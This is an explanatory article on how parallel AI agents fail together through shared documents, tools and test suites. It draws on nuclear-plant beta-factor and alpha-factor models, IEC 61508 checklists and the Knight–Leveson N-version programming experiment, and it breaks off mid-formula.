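# How parallel AI agents fail together through shared tools, documents and environments

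## Why several agents can amount to one

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, as well as by writing text. Developers often run several agents on the same task at once so that they can catch one agent's mistakes by comparing its work with that of the others. Engineers have long protected machinery in a similar way. A power station, for example, has more cooling pumps than it normally needs. This protection works as long as the units fail separately. When a shared cause disables all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure, several units protect no better than one. Parallel agents run this risk because they tend to read the same pages, call the same tools and face the same tests.

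### What an agent depends on

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers make it an agent by adding software that turns its output into actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as models that use tools in a loop. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The software adds the result of each call to the model's context (the text it works from), and the model generates the next step. The loop runs until the task is done or the agent reaches a step limit.

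Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model and adding passages from them to its context. The simplest form returns the passages in a search index that are most similar to the question. The agents in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) search repeatedly and adjust their queries based on what they find. Either way, the answer depends on text that someone else wrote and a search engine ranked. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (pages written to rank high in search results) over authoritative sources such as academic papers. New instructions on source quality helped. When agents consistently favor the same poor sources, a second agent is a poor check on the first.

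Coding agents also depend on an execution environment and a test suite. Their commands run in the execution environment, usually an isolated virtual machine or container with its own operating system, compiler, libraries and memory limit. The test suite is a collection of small programs that run the finished code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It is one example of a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an attempt passes. Other examples are a checker program and a second language model acting as reviewer. A verifier can pass a wrong result, called a false accept, or reject a correct one, called a false reject.

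### How developers combine parallel results

The simplest rule for combining agents' answers is a majority vote, which takes the answer that more than half of the agents give. It suits questions with short answers that a program can compare. Selection by tests suits programming, where two correct solutions rarely look alike. The developer runs many attempts and keeps one that passes the test suite. Only one attempt has to succeed, so the usual measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one correct solution in k attempts. In a merge, another agent writes a single result from the others' findings. For example, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system hands out parts of a question and combines the findings.

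Voting can correct agents' errors only if they fail on different tasks, or at least give different wrong answers. Selecting an attempt by testing can work even if 99 out of 100 attempts are bad, but one verifier usually judges all 100, and running more attempts doesn't improve the verifier. Merging agents' findings provides a check only where two agents covered the same point. If each agent works on a separate part of the question, the lead agent may never see a second opinion on any of it.

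### The arithmetic of three agents

Suppose three agents are each wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. All three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 tasks. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, since there are three possible pairs. A majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of tasks, compared with 10% for a single agent, without any improvement to the model.

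Now let one wrong document turn up in 5% of tasks, and let every agent that reads it accept it. In those tasks all three are wrong. In the remaining 95% the old arithmetic applies:

- all three wrong: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051, or 51 times in 1,000 tasks;
- a majority wrong: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 0.077, or 7.7%.

Part of this increase comes from the document making each agent less accurate on its own (14.5% of tasks wrong, up from 10%), not from sharing. To isolate the effect of sharing, we can assume the agents make fewer errors elsewhere, so that each still gets exactly 10% of all tasks wrong, with half of those errors caused by the document.

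| Case | One agent wrong | Majority of three wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Wrong document added in 5% of tasks | 14.5% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Same document, each agent's total held at 10% | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time could not tell the first row from the last. Yet in the last row the vote fails twice as often, and all three agents fail together fifty times as often. Adding agents would not help much. In the second row, going from three agents to five lowers the majority error from 7.7% to 5.8%, and no number of agents brings it below 5%.

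The sum leaves out another advantage of independent errors, which is that they can differ. If two of three agents give different wrong answers, neither answer has a majority, so the vote can still produce the correct one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts any two failures in a three-agent vote as a loss, and calls this a conservative approximation for that reason. Agents that copy the same wrong number from the same page lack this advantage because their wrong answers match.

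Assuming that every agent accepts the document is pessimistic, but less so than it seems. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of language-model agents and found that the agents respond more to error messages than to the content a tool returns. They tend to accept a wrong value if it is in the expected format.

Another measure of the loss is the number of independent opinions a group is worth. By a standard formula, n agents whose errors have correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents is worth more than two independent opinions. In the second row of the table, the correlation is about 0.31, so the three agents are worth about 1.9. This figure covers two very different kinds of task. The agents give three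 independent opinions on the 95% of tasks where the document doesn't appear, but only one on the tasks where it does.

### Root cause and coupling factor

Three people in a household set their watches by a kitchen clock that is ten minutes slow, and all three miss the same train. The slow clock is the root cause, the fault that makes each of them late. Their habit of setting their watches by it is the coupling factor, which exposes all three to the fault at once. If only one of them had used the kitchen clock, only that person would have been late, and the other two would have noticed. The shared habit would have done no harm if the clock had been right.

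For agents, a wrong number in a document is a root cause, and the search index that serves the document to all of them is a coupling factor. Correcting the number removes one fault, while giving the agents separate sources limits the reach of every fault in any one source, including those nobody has found yet. But separate sources cost more, and somebody has to check that they are independent. Three websites that copied the number from one press release count as one source. Reliability engineers estimate the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes that fail all the units at once, and call it the beta factor.

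### Errors from the models and errors from outside

Agents can also fail together because their models share a weakness, even when nothing is wrong with their documents or tools. Agents working in parallel usually run on copies of one model. Reid and colleagues note that even models from different companies have similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training text. If a misconception is common in that text, several models may have learned it.

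Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models in pairs, looking at the questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions, and more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones.

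*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the share of questions every model in a pool gets wrong limits how accurate the pool can be, because no vote, or other rule that picks one of the models' answers, can be right on those questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, so looking at agents two at a time can understate how often they all fail together.

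Some of these shared errors occur because the questions are hard rather than because the agents share a misconception. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on the cooperative card game Hanabi, where each copy had to work out what a teammate would do. Differences in difficulty between teammates were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Some models made even more joint errors than difficulty explained.

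The failures discussed below come from outside the models, in a document, tool, test suite, specification or environment that more than one agent depends on. They need different remedies from errors that originate in the models. Mixing models from several companies can reduce model-side errors, but He and Yu (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* that it gives no structural protection when all of the models read the same corrupted data. They write that "three votes may constitute only one epistemic witness". Having one model read separate sources guards against a bad source but leaves the model's own blind spots in place.

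In principle, a simple experiment separates errors caused by a shared model from errors caused by a shared document. The experimenter changes the model and the document one at a time and sees which change removes the error. In practice, the two causes are easily confused, because every study of model errors also relies on shared questions and a shared grading program. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers, which put one model's accuracy off by 26 percentage points until he regraded everything. When all 67 models miss a problem, the score alone doesn't show whether the problem is too hard for them or its answer key is wrong.

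### When all agree, and when all are stopped

A shared fault outside the models can lead all the agents to deliver the same wrong result, as the wrong document does. It can also stop them all, as when a compiler crashes on every attempt or a test rejects every correct program.

In the first case, people can trust the agents' agreement more than they should. When the three agents from the first row of the table answer a yes-or-no question and split two to one, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. When they are unanimous, they are wrong only about once in 730 cases. If they are given the wrong document in 5% of tasks, a split vote is still wrong 10% of the time, but a unanimous one is now wrong 6.9% of the time. Unanimity is then little more reassuring than a split vote, and about 98% of unanimous errors come from the document. A common safeguard, sending a case to a human reviewer when the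 agents disagree, misses these errors because the agents agree.

A model's confidence is also weak evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 graduate-level science questions and found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some wrong answers, which each model gave consistently across runs. The sample is small, with only 12 shared errors in one of the comparisons. The paper lists flaws in the questions as one possible explanation, which would be a cause outside the models.

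When every agent fails, the task may be beyond the model, or a broken environment or test may make it impossible for anyone to pass. People naturally conclude that the task was too hard, but both problems produce the same record of failures, however many times the agents try. More attempts can only rule out a task that is difficult but within the model's reach. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten failures in a row would be unremarkable (35% likely), while a hundred would be almost impossible (about 1 in 38,000).

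Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that attempts which fail because of the same limit in the environment, such as too little memory, are not independent. It also says that when the strongest models never succeed at a task in many attempts, the task is most often broken. The guide's example is Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose random results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grading program that marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs the score was 95%, but the second run also used less restrictive scaffolding, so the repairs do not account for the whole gain.

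Anthropic recommends reading the records of failed attempts and writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known correct result that has to pass every test. If the reference solution also fails in the agents' own environment, the difficulty of the task alone does not explain the agents' failures.

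## Redundant pumps and valves in nuclear plants

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how often they happen, so nuclear engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual pumps, valves and generators. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. It can greatly underestimate the risk if it treats those failures as independent, because one flooded pump room or one bad batch of lubricant can disable several pumps at once. For example, if three pumps each fail once in 1,000 starts, assuming independence implies that all three fail together only once in a billion starts.

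In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the beta factor as a simple correction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a full procedure for analyzing common-cause failures in 1988 (NUREG/CR-4780) and guidelines for modeling them in 1998 (NUREG/CR-5485). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk analysts at American plants still rely mainly on models from those two reports. Several members of the research team work at Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the NRC's database of common-cause failures.

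### Two relief valves and one calibration procedure

A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel reaches a set value, letting fluid out before the vessel bursts. Designers often fit two where one would be enough. In an example from NUREG/CR-5485, technicians set both valves wrongly because they followed the same faulty calibration procedure. If the procedure gives a set pressure that is too high, both valves will pass any check that relies on it but stay shut when they should open, even though neither has a mechanical fault.

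The wrong value in the procedure is the root cause, and the use of one procedure for both valves is the coupling factor. An engineer can correct the root cause by checking the set pressure against the vessel's design limit. To weaken the coupling, the plant can have different technicians calibrate the two valves in different months, with different gauges, and test the first valve before anyone touches the second. But a second technician who follows the same procedure will set the same wrong pressure. To protect against an error in the procedure itself, the plant needs a second procedure written by someone who calculated the pressure independently.

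Using separate procedures for two valves takes extra work and makes it more likely that at least one valve is wrong. Suppose any procedure has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. With one procedure, both valves are wrong with probability 1%, and otherwise both are right. With two independent procedures, both valves are wrong with probability 0.01%, but at least one is wrong with probability 1.99%. When one working valve is enough, the much lower chance of losing both is worth nearly doubling the chance that something is wrong. The two valves also differ whenever only one procedure is wrong, which gives maintenance staff a reason to look for the error.

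### The beta-factor model

Let Q be the probability that a unit fails when the plant calls on it, and β the fraction of Q that comes from causes which fail all the redundant units at once. The unit's failure probability then has two parts:

- failures of that unit alone: (1 − β)Q;
- failures of all the units together: βQ.

Two units both fail if each happens to fail on its own, or if a shared cause strikes:

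P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The first term is squared because it covers two separate failures, whereas the second covers a single event that disables both units. With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.09² + 0.01 = 0.0181, compared with 0.01 for independent units. Adding the terms slightly overstates the probability that both units fail, since the shared cause sometimes strikes two units that would have failed anyway, but the difference here is less than 0.0001.

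For n units the first term becomes ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly. The second term stays where it is.

| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01073 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01007 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |

The third unit removes about 40% of the remaining risk and the fourth about 6%. Adding more units then helps very little, because no number of them brings the risk below βQ, which is 0.01 here. The same model, with β = 0.5, describes the three agents that got half their errors from one wrong document.

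A β of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint failures of units that fail one time in ten. It does far more damage to reliable equipment. Dividing the formula for two units by Q² gives the ratio of the true risk to the risk under independence:

(1 − β)² + β/Q

For Q = 0.1, the ratio is 1.81. For a pump that fails once in 1,000 starts (Q = 0.001), it is about 101, so nearly all joint failures of pumps this reliable come from shared causes.

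β is the fraction of a unit's failures that are shared, so it can rise without anything getting worse. If the manufacturer halves the independent failures in the example, from 0.09 to 0.045, and the shared ones stay at 0.01, β rises from 10% to 18%. β would also rise for agents if their model improved but they kept reading the same documents. Comparing β between two systems therefore means little without their values of Q.

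### Shared causes that reach only some of the units

Fleming's original model treats every shared cause as one that disables the whole group. With two units that is no simplification, but in a group of three, a cause may reach two pumps and miss the third. The multiple Greek letter model, which dates from the 1980s, adds a parameter for each further unit. Beta becomes the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes which fail at least one other unit as well. Gamma (γ) is the fraction of that part in which the cause fails at least two others. A group of four needs a third letter, delta, and so on. For three units, the probabilities are:

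- one particular unit fails alone: (1 − β)Q;
- a shared cause fails one particular pair: ½β(1 − γ)Q;
- a shared cause fails all three: βγQ.

The factor of one half is there because each unit belongs to two different pairs. With Q = 0.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the three values are 0.09, 0.0025 and 0.005. Setting γ to 1 makes the pair term zero and restores the simple beta-factor model.

The extra parameter can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on how many units the system needs. If any one of three pumps can cool the reactor, a shared cause stops the cooling only if it disables all three, which has a probability of 0.005. The simple model overestimates this at 0.01. A majority vote among three agents fails when at least two are wrong. There are three possible pairs, each with a probability of 0.0025, so shared causes defeat the vote with probability 3 × 0.0025 + 0.005 = 0.0125, which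 the simple model underestimates at 0.01. The beta factor is therefore conservative, as engineers often call it, when only one pump has to work, but it can understate the risk for three voting agents, because two may open the same page while the third opens another.

The alpha-factor model starts from events instead of units. Ma and colleagues define α_k as the probability that a failure event, once it happens, involves exactly k of the m units in the group. The analyst estimates it by counting:

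α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of recorded events in which k units failed from one cause. Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 events. One pump failed in 95 of them, two pumps failed in 3, and all three failed in 2. Then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. These events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 individual pump failures. Twelve of those came from shared causes, so β is 12/107, or about 11%. Six of the twelve occurred in events where all three pumps failed, so γ is 6/12, or 0.5.

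The two models can describe the same risk, but uncertainty is easier to handle with alpha factors, which are calculated by counting each event in the plant records once. Counting by pump would record the two triple failures in the example as six failures, which can overstate the amount of evidence.

The analyst has to decide which components form a group before counting failures. A report by the NRC describes a group as components with a high potential for failing from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. If the analyst adds a pump that has little in common with the others, it will usually keep working when a shared cause disables them, so complete failure will look rarer than it is among the similar pumps.

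### Estimates from plant records

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an α₂ of 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 involves two pumps. For a pair of pumps, that corresponds to a β of about 2.1%, compared with 10% in the worked example. If each pump fails once in 1,000 starts, this β still makes a joint failure about 22 times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently.

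The figure averages over all causes of failure, and the nuclear industry has objected to that average. When something goes wrong at a plant, the NRC assesses how much the event added to the risk of an accident. If excessive heat disabled one pump, the industry argues, the chance that a second pump was also in danger should not include maintenance mistakes and design errors that had nothing to do with the event. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, address the problem by treating common-cause events according to their causes. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the causal alpha-factor model, the analyst sorts failure events into five groups and calculates a separate α₂ within each:

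α₂ for a cause = events of that cause that fail two units / all events of that cause

| Cause of the pump's failure to start | α₂ |
|---|---|
| Environment (heat, smoke, vibration, debris in the water) | 0.0347 |
| Human action (maintenance errors, wrong or ignored procedures) | 0.0194 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 |
| All causes together | 0.0107 |

The overall figure, 0.0107, is an average weighted by each cause's number of events. Three of the five groups lie above it, so the other two, faults inside the component and a mixed category called "other", must average less. A worn bearing usually affects only one pump, but pumps in the same room or on the same water intake are exposed to the same heat or debris. When a failure has an environmental cause, the estimated chance that it involved two pumps is one in 29, compared with one in 93 overall. The relief valve failures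 belong to the human group, which in the NRC's classification includes inadequate calibration procedures.

The contrast is larger for some other equipment. Across component types and failure modes, Ma and colleagues found environmental alpha factors as much as 1,500% above the general value, while those for faults inside the component ranged from about 90% below it to 20% above. They see two weaknesses in the method: the database's causes often do not match the shortcomings inspectors are assessing, and filling each category means pooling failures of dissimilar equipment. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) also examine the method, from the industry's side, in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*.

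For now, Ma and colleagues prefer a different refinement. Because common-cause failures are rare, analysts estimate a component's alpha factor by starting with a prior, an estimate based on a wider class of equipment, and adjusting it as the component's own events are recorded. They used to use one general prior for all equipment. When the laboratory calculated separate priors, those for pumps and generators were 40–70% lower than the general one, those for valves 20–100% higher, and those for strainers about two to three times higher. Strainers filter debris out of cooling water, so they presumably fail together when a lot of weed or silt arrives at once. The choice of prior largely determines the estimate for a component with few recorded failures, but matters much less for one with many.

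Common-cause failures are also becoming rarer. Ma and colleagues give the counts below for American plants. A complete failure is one that disabled the whole group.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete failures | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
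| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Only 69 of the 405 events were complete failures, which is a good reason to use a model that includes partial ones. The decline is good for the plants, but it makes their risk harder to estimate. If such events happen at random, two complete failures in four years are consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 16 years and nearly two a year. The laboratory uses a rolling window of 15 years, so the early years, which had more failures, have already dropped out. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become increasingly difficult and say it may need a new method.

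### Known dependencies belong in the fault tree

Two pumps on one electrical supply both stop when the supply fails. Engineers put that failure in a fault tree instead of including it in β. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of cooling water, and works down to the basic faults that can cause it. Its branches join at gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything below it has failed, and an OR gate does so if anything below it has failed. The two pumps join at an AND gate. The power supply joins above them at an OR gate, because losing it is enough to stop the water.

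The pumps' need for electricity is a functional dependency, which an analyst can read from the wiring diagram without inferring it from failure statistics. The analyst therefore gives the supply its own event and probability, and uses β for the shared causes that the tree leaves out. If the failure records used to estimate β also include power failures, the calculation counts them twice. If power failures appear only in β, giving each pump its own supply will change the real risk but not the calculated risk.

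In practice, the records do not always follow the rule. The NRC's list of causes, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, has a code for failures due to the state of another component. Its example is a diesel generator that failed because the storage tanks had no fuel, and a generator's need for fuel is clearly a functional dependency.

Digital control systems have revived the question of what counts as a common-cause failure. Ma and colleagues distinguish a flaw that disables redundant copies of the control software from the failure of one control system that several pumps and valves depend on. People worried about digital technology often mean the second when they speak of common-cause failure. Ma and colleagues recommend modeling it explicitly as a functional dependency and reserving the statistical treatment for redundant parts that fail together. Parallel copies of a language model that share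 a misconception resemble the redundant software, while a tool that every agent calls resembles the single control system.

A developer can therefore give the tool its own place in the tree. Suppose it is unavailable on 2% of tasks and no agent can finish without it. When it works, three agents each fail on 10% of tasks, with β = 0.1. The probability that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0107 = 0.0305

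If the agents can switch to a second tool that fails independently and just as often, both tools are down on 0.04% of tasks, and the probability falls to 0.0111. The tree shows how much the second tool reduces the risk, but including the outages in β would hide this. Each agent would then fail on 11.8% of tasks, and β would be about 0.25. These figures reproduce the present risk, but the developer could not use this β to judge a second tool, and another team with a more dependable tool could not use it at all.

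The tree needs separate events for outages of the tool and for plausible but wrong values that it returns. The developer can get the frequency of outages from the tool's logs. Wrong values leave no such record, so their probability may be little more than a guess, but the agents' dependence on the tool is just as certain. β then covers only the sharing that nobody has identified, such as two search tools that turn out to use the same index. Once the developer discovers that overlap, they move it into the tree too.

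### Setting beta by checklist

A plant that hasn't been built has no failure records, so engineers often use a questionnaire to set β for refineries, oil platforms and other process plants. The best-known questionnaire is in part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems (IEC, 2010). It appears in an annex on hardware-related common-cause failures, so it isn't a method for scoring software mistakes.

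The questionnaire has 37 questions about eight kinds of defense, as Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, explain. The eight include physical separation, diversity, staff training and testing under harsh conditions. Most questions concern channels, which are the redundant chains of sensor, electronics and valve that can each shut the process down. Some examples, in shortened form:

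- Do the signal cables of the channels follow separate routes all the way?
- Do the sensors rely on different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature?
- Do the devices come from different manufacturers, and not from one manufacturer under two labels?
- Do different people maintain the channels, at different times?
- After maintenance on one channel, do its diagnostic tests have to run satisfactorily before work starts on the next?

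Each answer earns points, and the total determines β. The relative weights are easier to see in a related method, BETAPLUS. Its scoring sheet, *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* of the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, lists maximum scores in two columns. In the first column, programmable channels earn up to 85 points for being on separate circuit boards and up to 95 for being in separate rooms or buildings. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100. Moving identical equipment from separate boards to separate buildings therefore raises the maximum by only 10 points.

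IEC's method produces two values, because many shared causes do not strike all channels at the same instant. If overheating damages one channel on Monday and the next on Thursday, an automatic test on Tuesday gives staff time to save the second. A separate factor, β_D, therefore applies to the dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, and β to those they miss. Rao and colleagues give the rate of common-cause failures as

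λ_CC = λ_DU × β + λ_DD × β_D

where λ_DU is a channel's rate of undetected dangerous failures and λ_DD its rate of detected ones. With one undetected and nine detected failures per million hours, β = 10% and β_D = 5%, the result is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 common-cause failures per million hours.

Rao and colleagues object that the standard doesn't explain where the points come from, so nobody can tell how much weight to give an added question about a new technology. They propose 33 more questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers, and borrow a different scoring method. The company's safety culture sets a ceiling on β of 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor, and the answers determine how much of the ceiling applies. This makes the checklist easy to extend, but the ceilings also rest on judgment and experience. Rao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a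 realistic system but don't compare its results with recorded failures.

Such a comparison exists for the generic values that companies often use without a checklist. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, discussed the failures with operating staff, and sorted them into independent and dependent ones. For every type of equipment, the new values were at least twice as high as the industry's earlier ones, which rested mostly on expert judgment and nuclear figures. The table covers only dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had missed.

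| Equipment | Failures | Involving a common cause | β in 2013 handbook | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

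The raw shares are higher still. For shutdown valves, the share is 68 of 279 failures, or 24%, which is twice the suggested β. A lower β can be reasonable, because a cause that disables three valves out of fifty will usually leave at least one valve of any given redundant pair working. But the gap means β depends on how the analyst turns recorded failures into a parameter, as well as on the failures themselves.

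Hauge and colleagues also found large differences between installations. Some had no common-cause failures in a type of equipment that failed together unusually often elsewhere, so an average over the six may describe none of them well. Nuclear analysts' estimates come from records kept separately for each reactor. Ma and colleagues report a concern that these estimates exaggerate the risk of joint failure when analysts apply them to generators at two neighboring reactors, which probably have less in common than generators at the same reactor.

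None of these critics proposes giving up β. Hauge and colleagues supply a checklist for each type of equipment, for adjusting the generic value to an installation's conditions and identifying defenses that would lower it. A draft revision of the standard from IEC (2025) also keeps the beta-factor approach. Even a rough β is much better than assuming that failures are independent. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands and the true β is 12%, an analyst who uses the old 5% underestimates their joint failures by a factor of 2.4, while one who assumes independence underestimates them by a factor of about 120.

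The checklist's questions apply to agents better than its scores do. A developer can ask whether one person maintains both tools, or whether two data suppliers are the same company under different names. But the scores reflect engineers' experience with cables, sensors and circuit boards, so β for agents has to be estimated from agents' own failures. Researchers have begun to do this for language models that read the same page.

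## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in its code, because both copies give the same wrong output on the same input. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, a document describing what the program must do. All the versions run on each input, and a voter selects the majority output. This protection depends on the versions failing independently.

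By the mid-1980s Airbus had put two separately written programs into the slat and flap controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that developers could also save on testing, since two versions were unlikely to share a mistake. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran the first experiment designed to check this and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

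### One million radar readings

Twenty-seven students, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they all had the same specification, the same 15 worked examples and the same supplied function for comparing numbers to limited precision. When a student's question exposed a flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they were looking for.

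The researchers ran the accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already gone through several million test cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. Yet on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together:

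| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some overlap would occur by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

If P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input, the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of the terms P₀pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail at 127 if failures are independent, about a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected value, when 2.33 would have been enough to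 reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Common teaching at one university doesn't explain the overlap, since all the shared faults that had been analyzed involved versions from both schools. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

In the published counts, the average version failed on 702 inputs. If three versions voted, a majority would fail on about 37, averaged over every possible group of three. That is 95% fewer failures than a single version, but more than 30 times the roughly one expected if versions failed independently. For an average pair, shared failures make up about 1.8% of a version's failures, close to the β of 2.1% for pairs of pumps that fail to start.

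### Mistakes that several programmers made

Some of the 15 conditions require the program to compare angles. Four programmers compared the cosines instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the cosine hardly changes near 0° and 180°, so a function with limited precision can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

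Another fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, the first failed too.

Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not on the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. An error in the specification might not have shown up in their counts, because the gold program could have contained it too.

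### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who work apart can still find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this alone is enough to rule out independence. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version fails on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

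P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. If failures were independent, there would be only the first term, (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a program receives only two inputs, equally often. If 1% of versions fail on the easy input and 19% fail on the hard one, versions fail 10% of the time on average.

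| | Easy input | Hard input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails, θ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Two versions both fail, θ² | 0.0001 | 0.0361 | 0.0181 |

If the two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.10² = 0.01, so the true figure is 81% higher. It happens to equal the joint failure probability of two units with Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, although no single cause disabled both versions here.

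Voting can increase failures on very hard inputs. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote among three versions fails on it 65% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, both versions fail with probability

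E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

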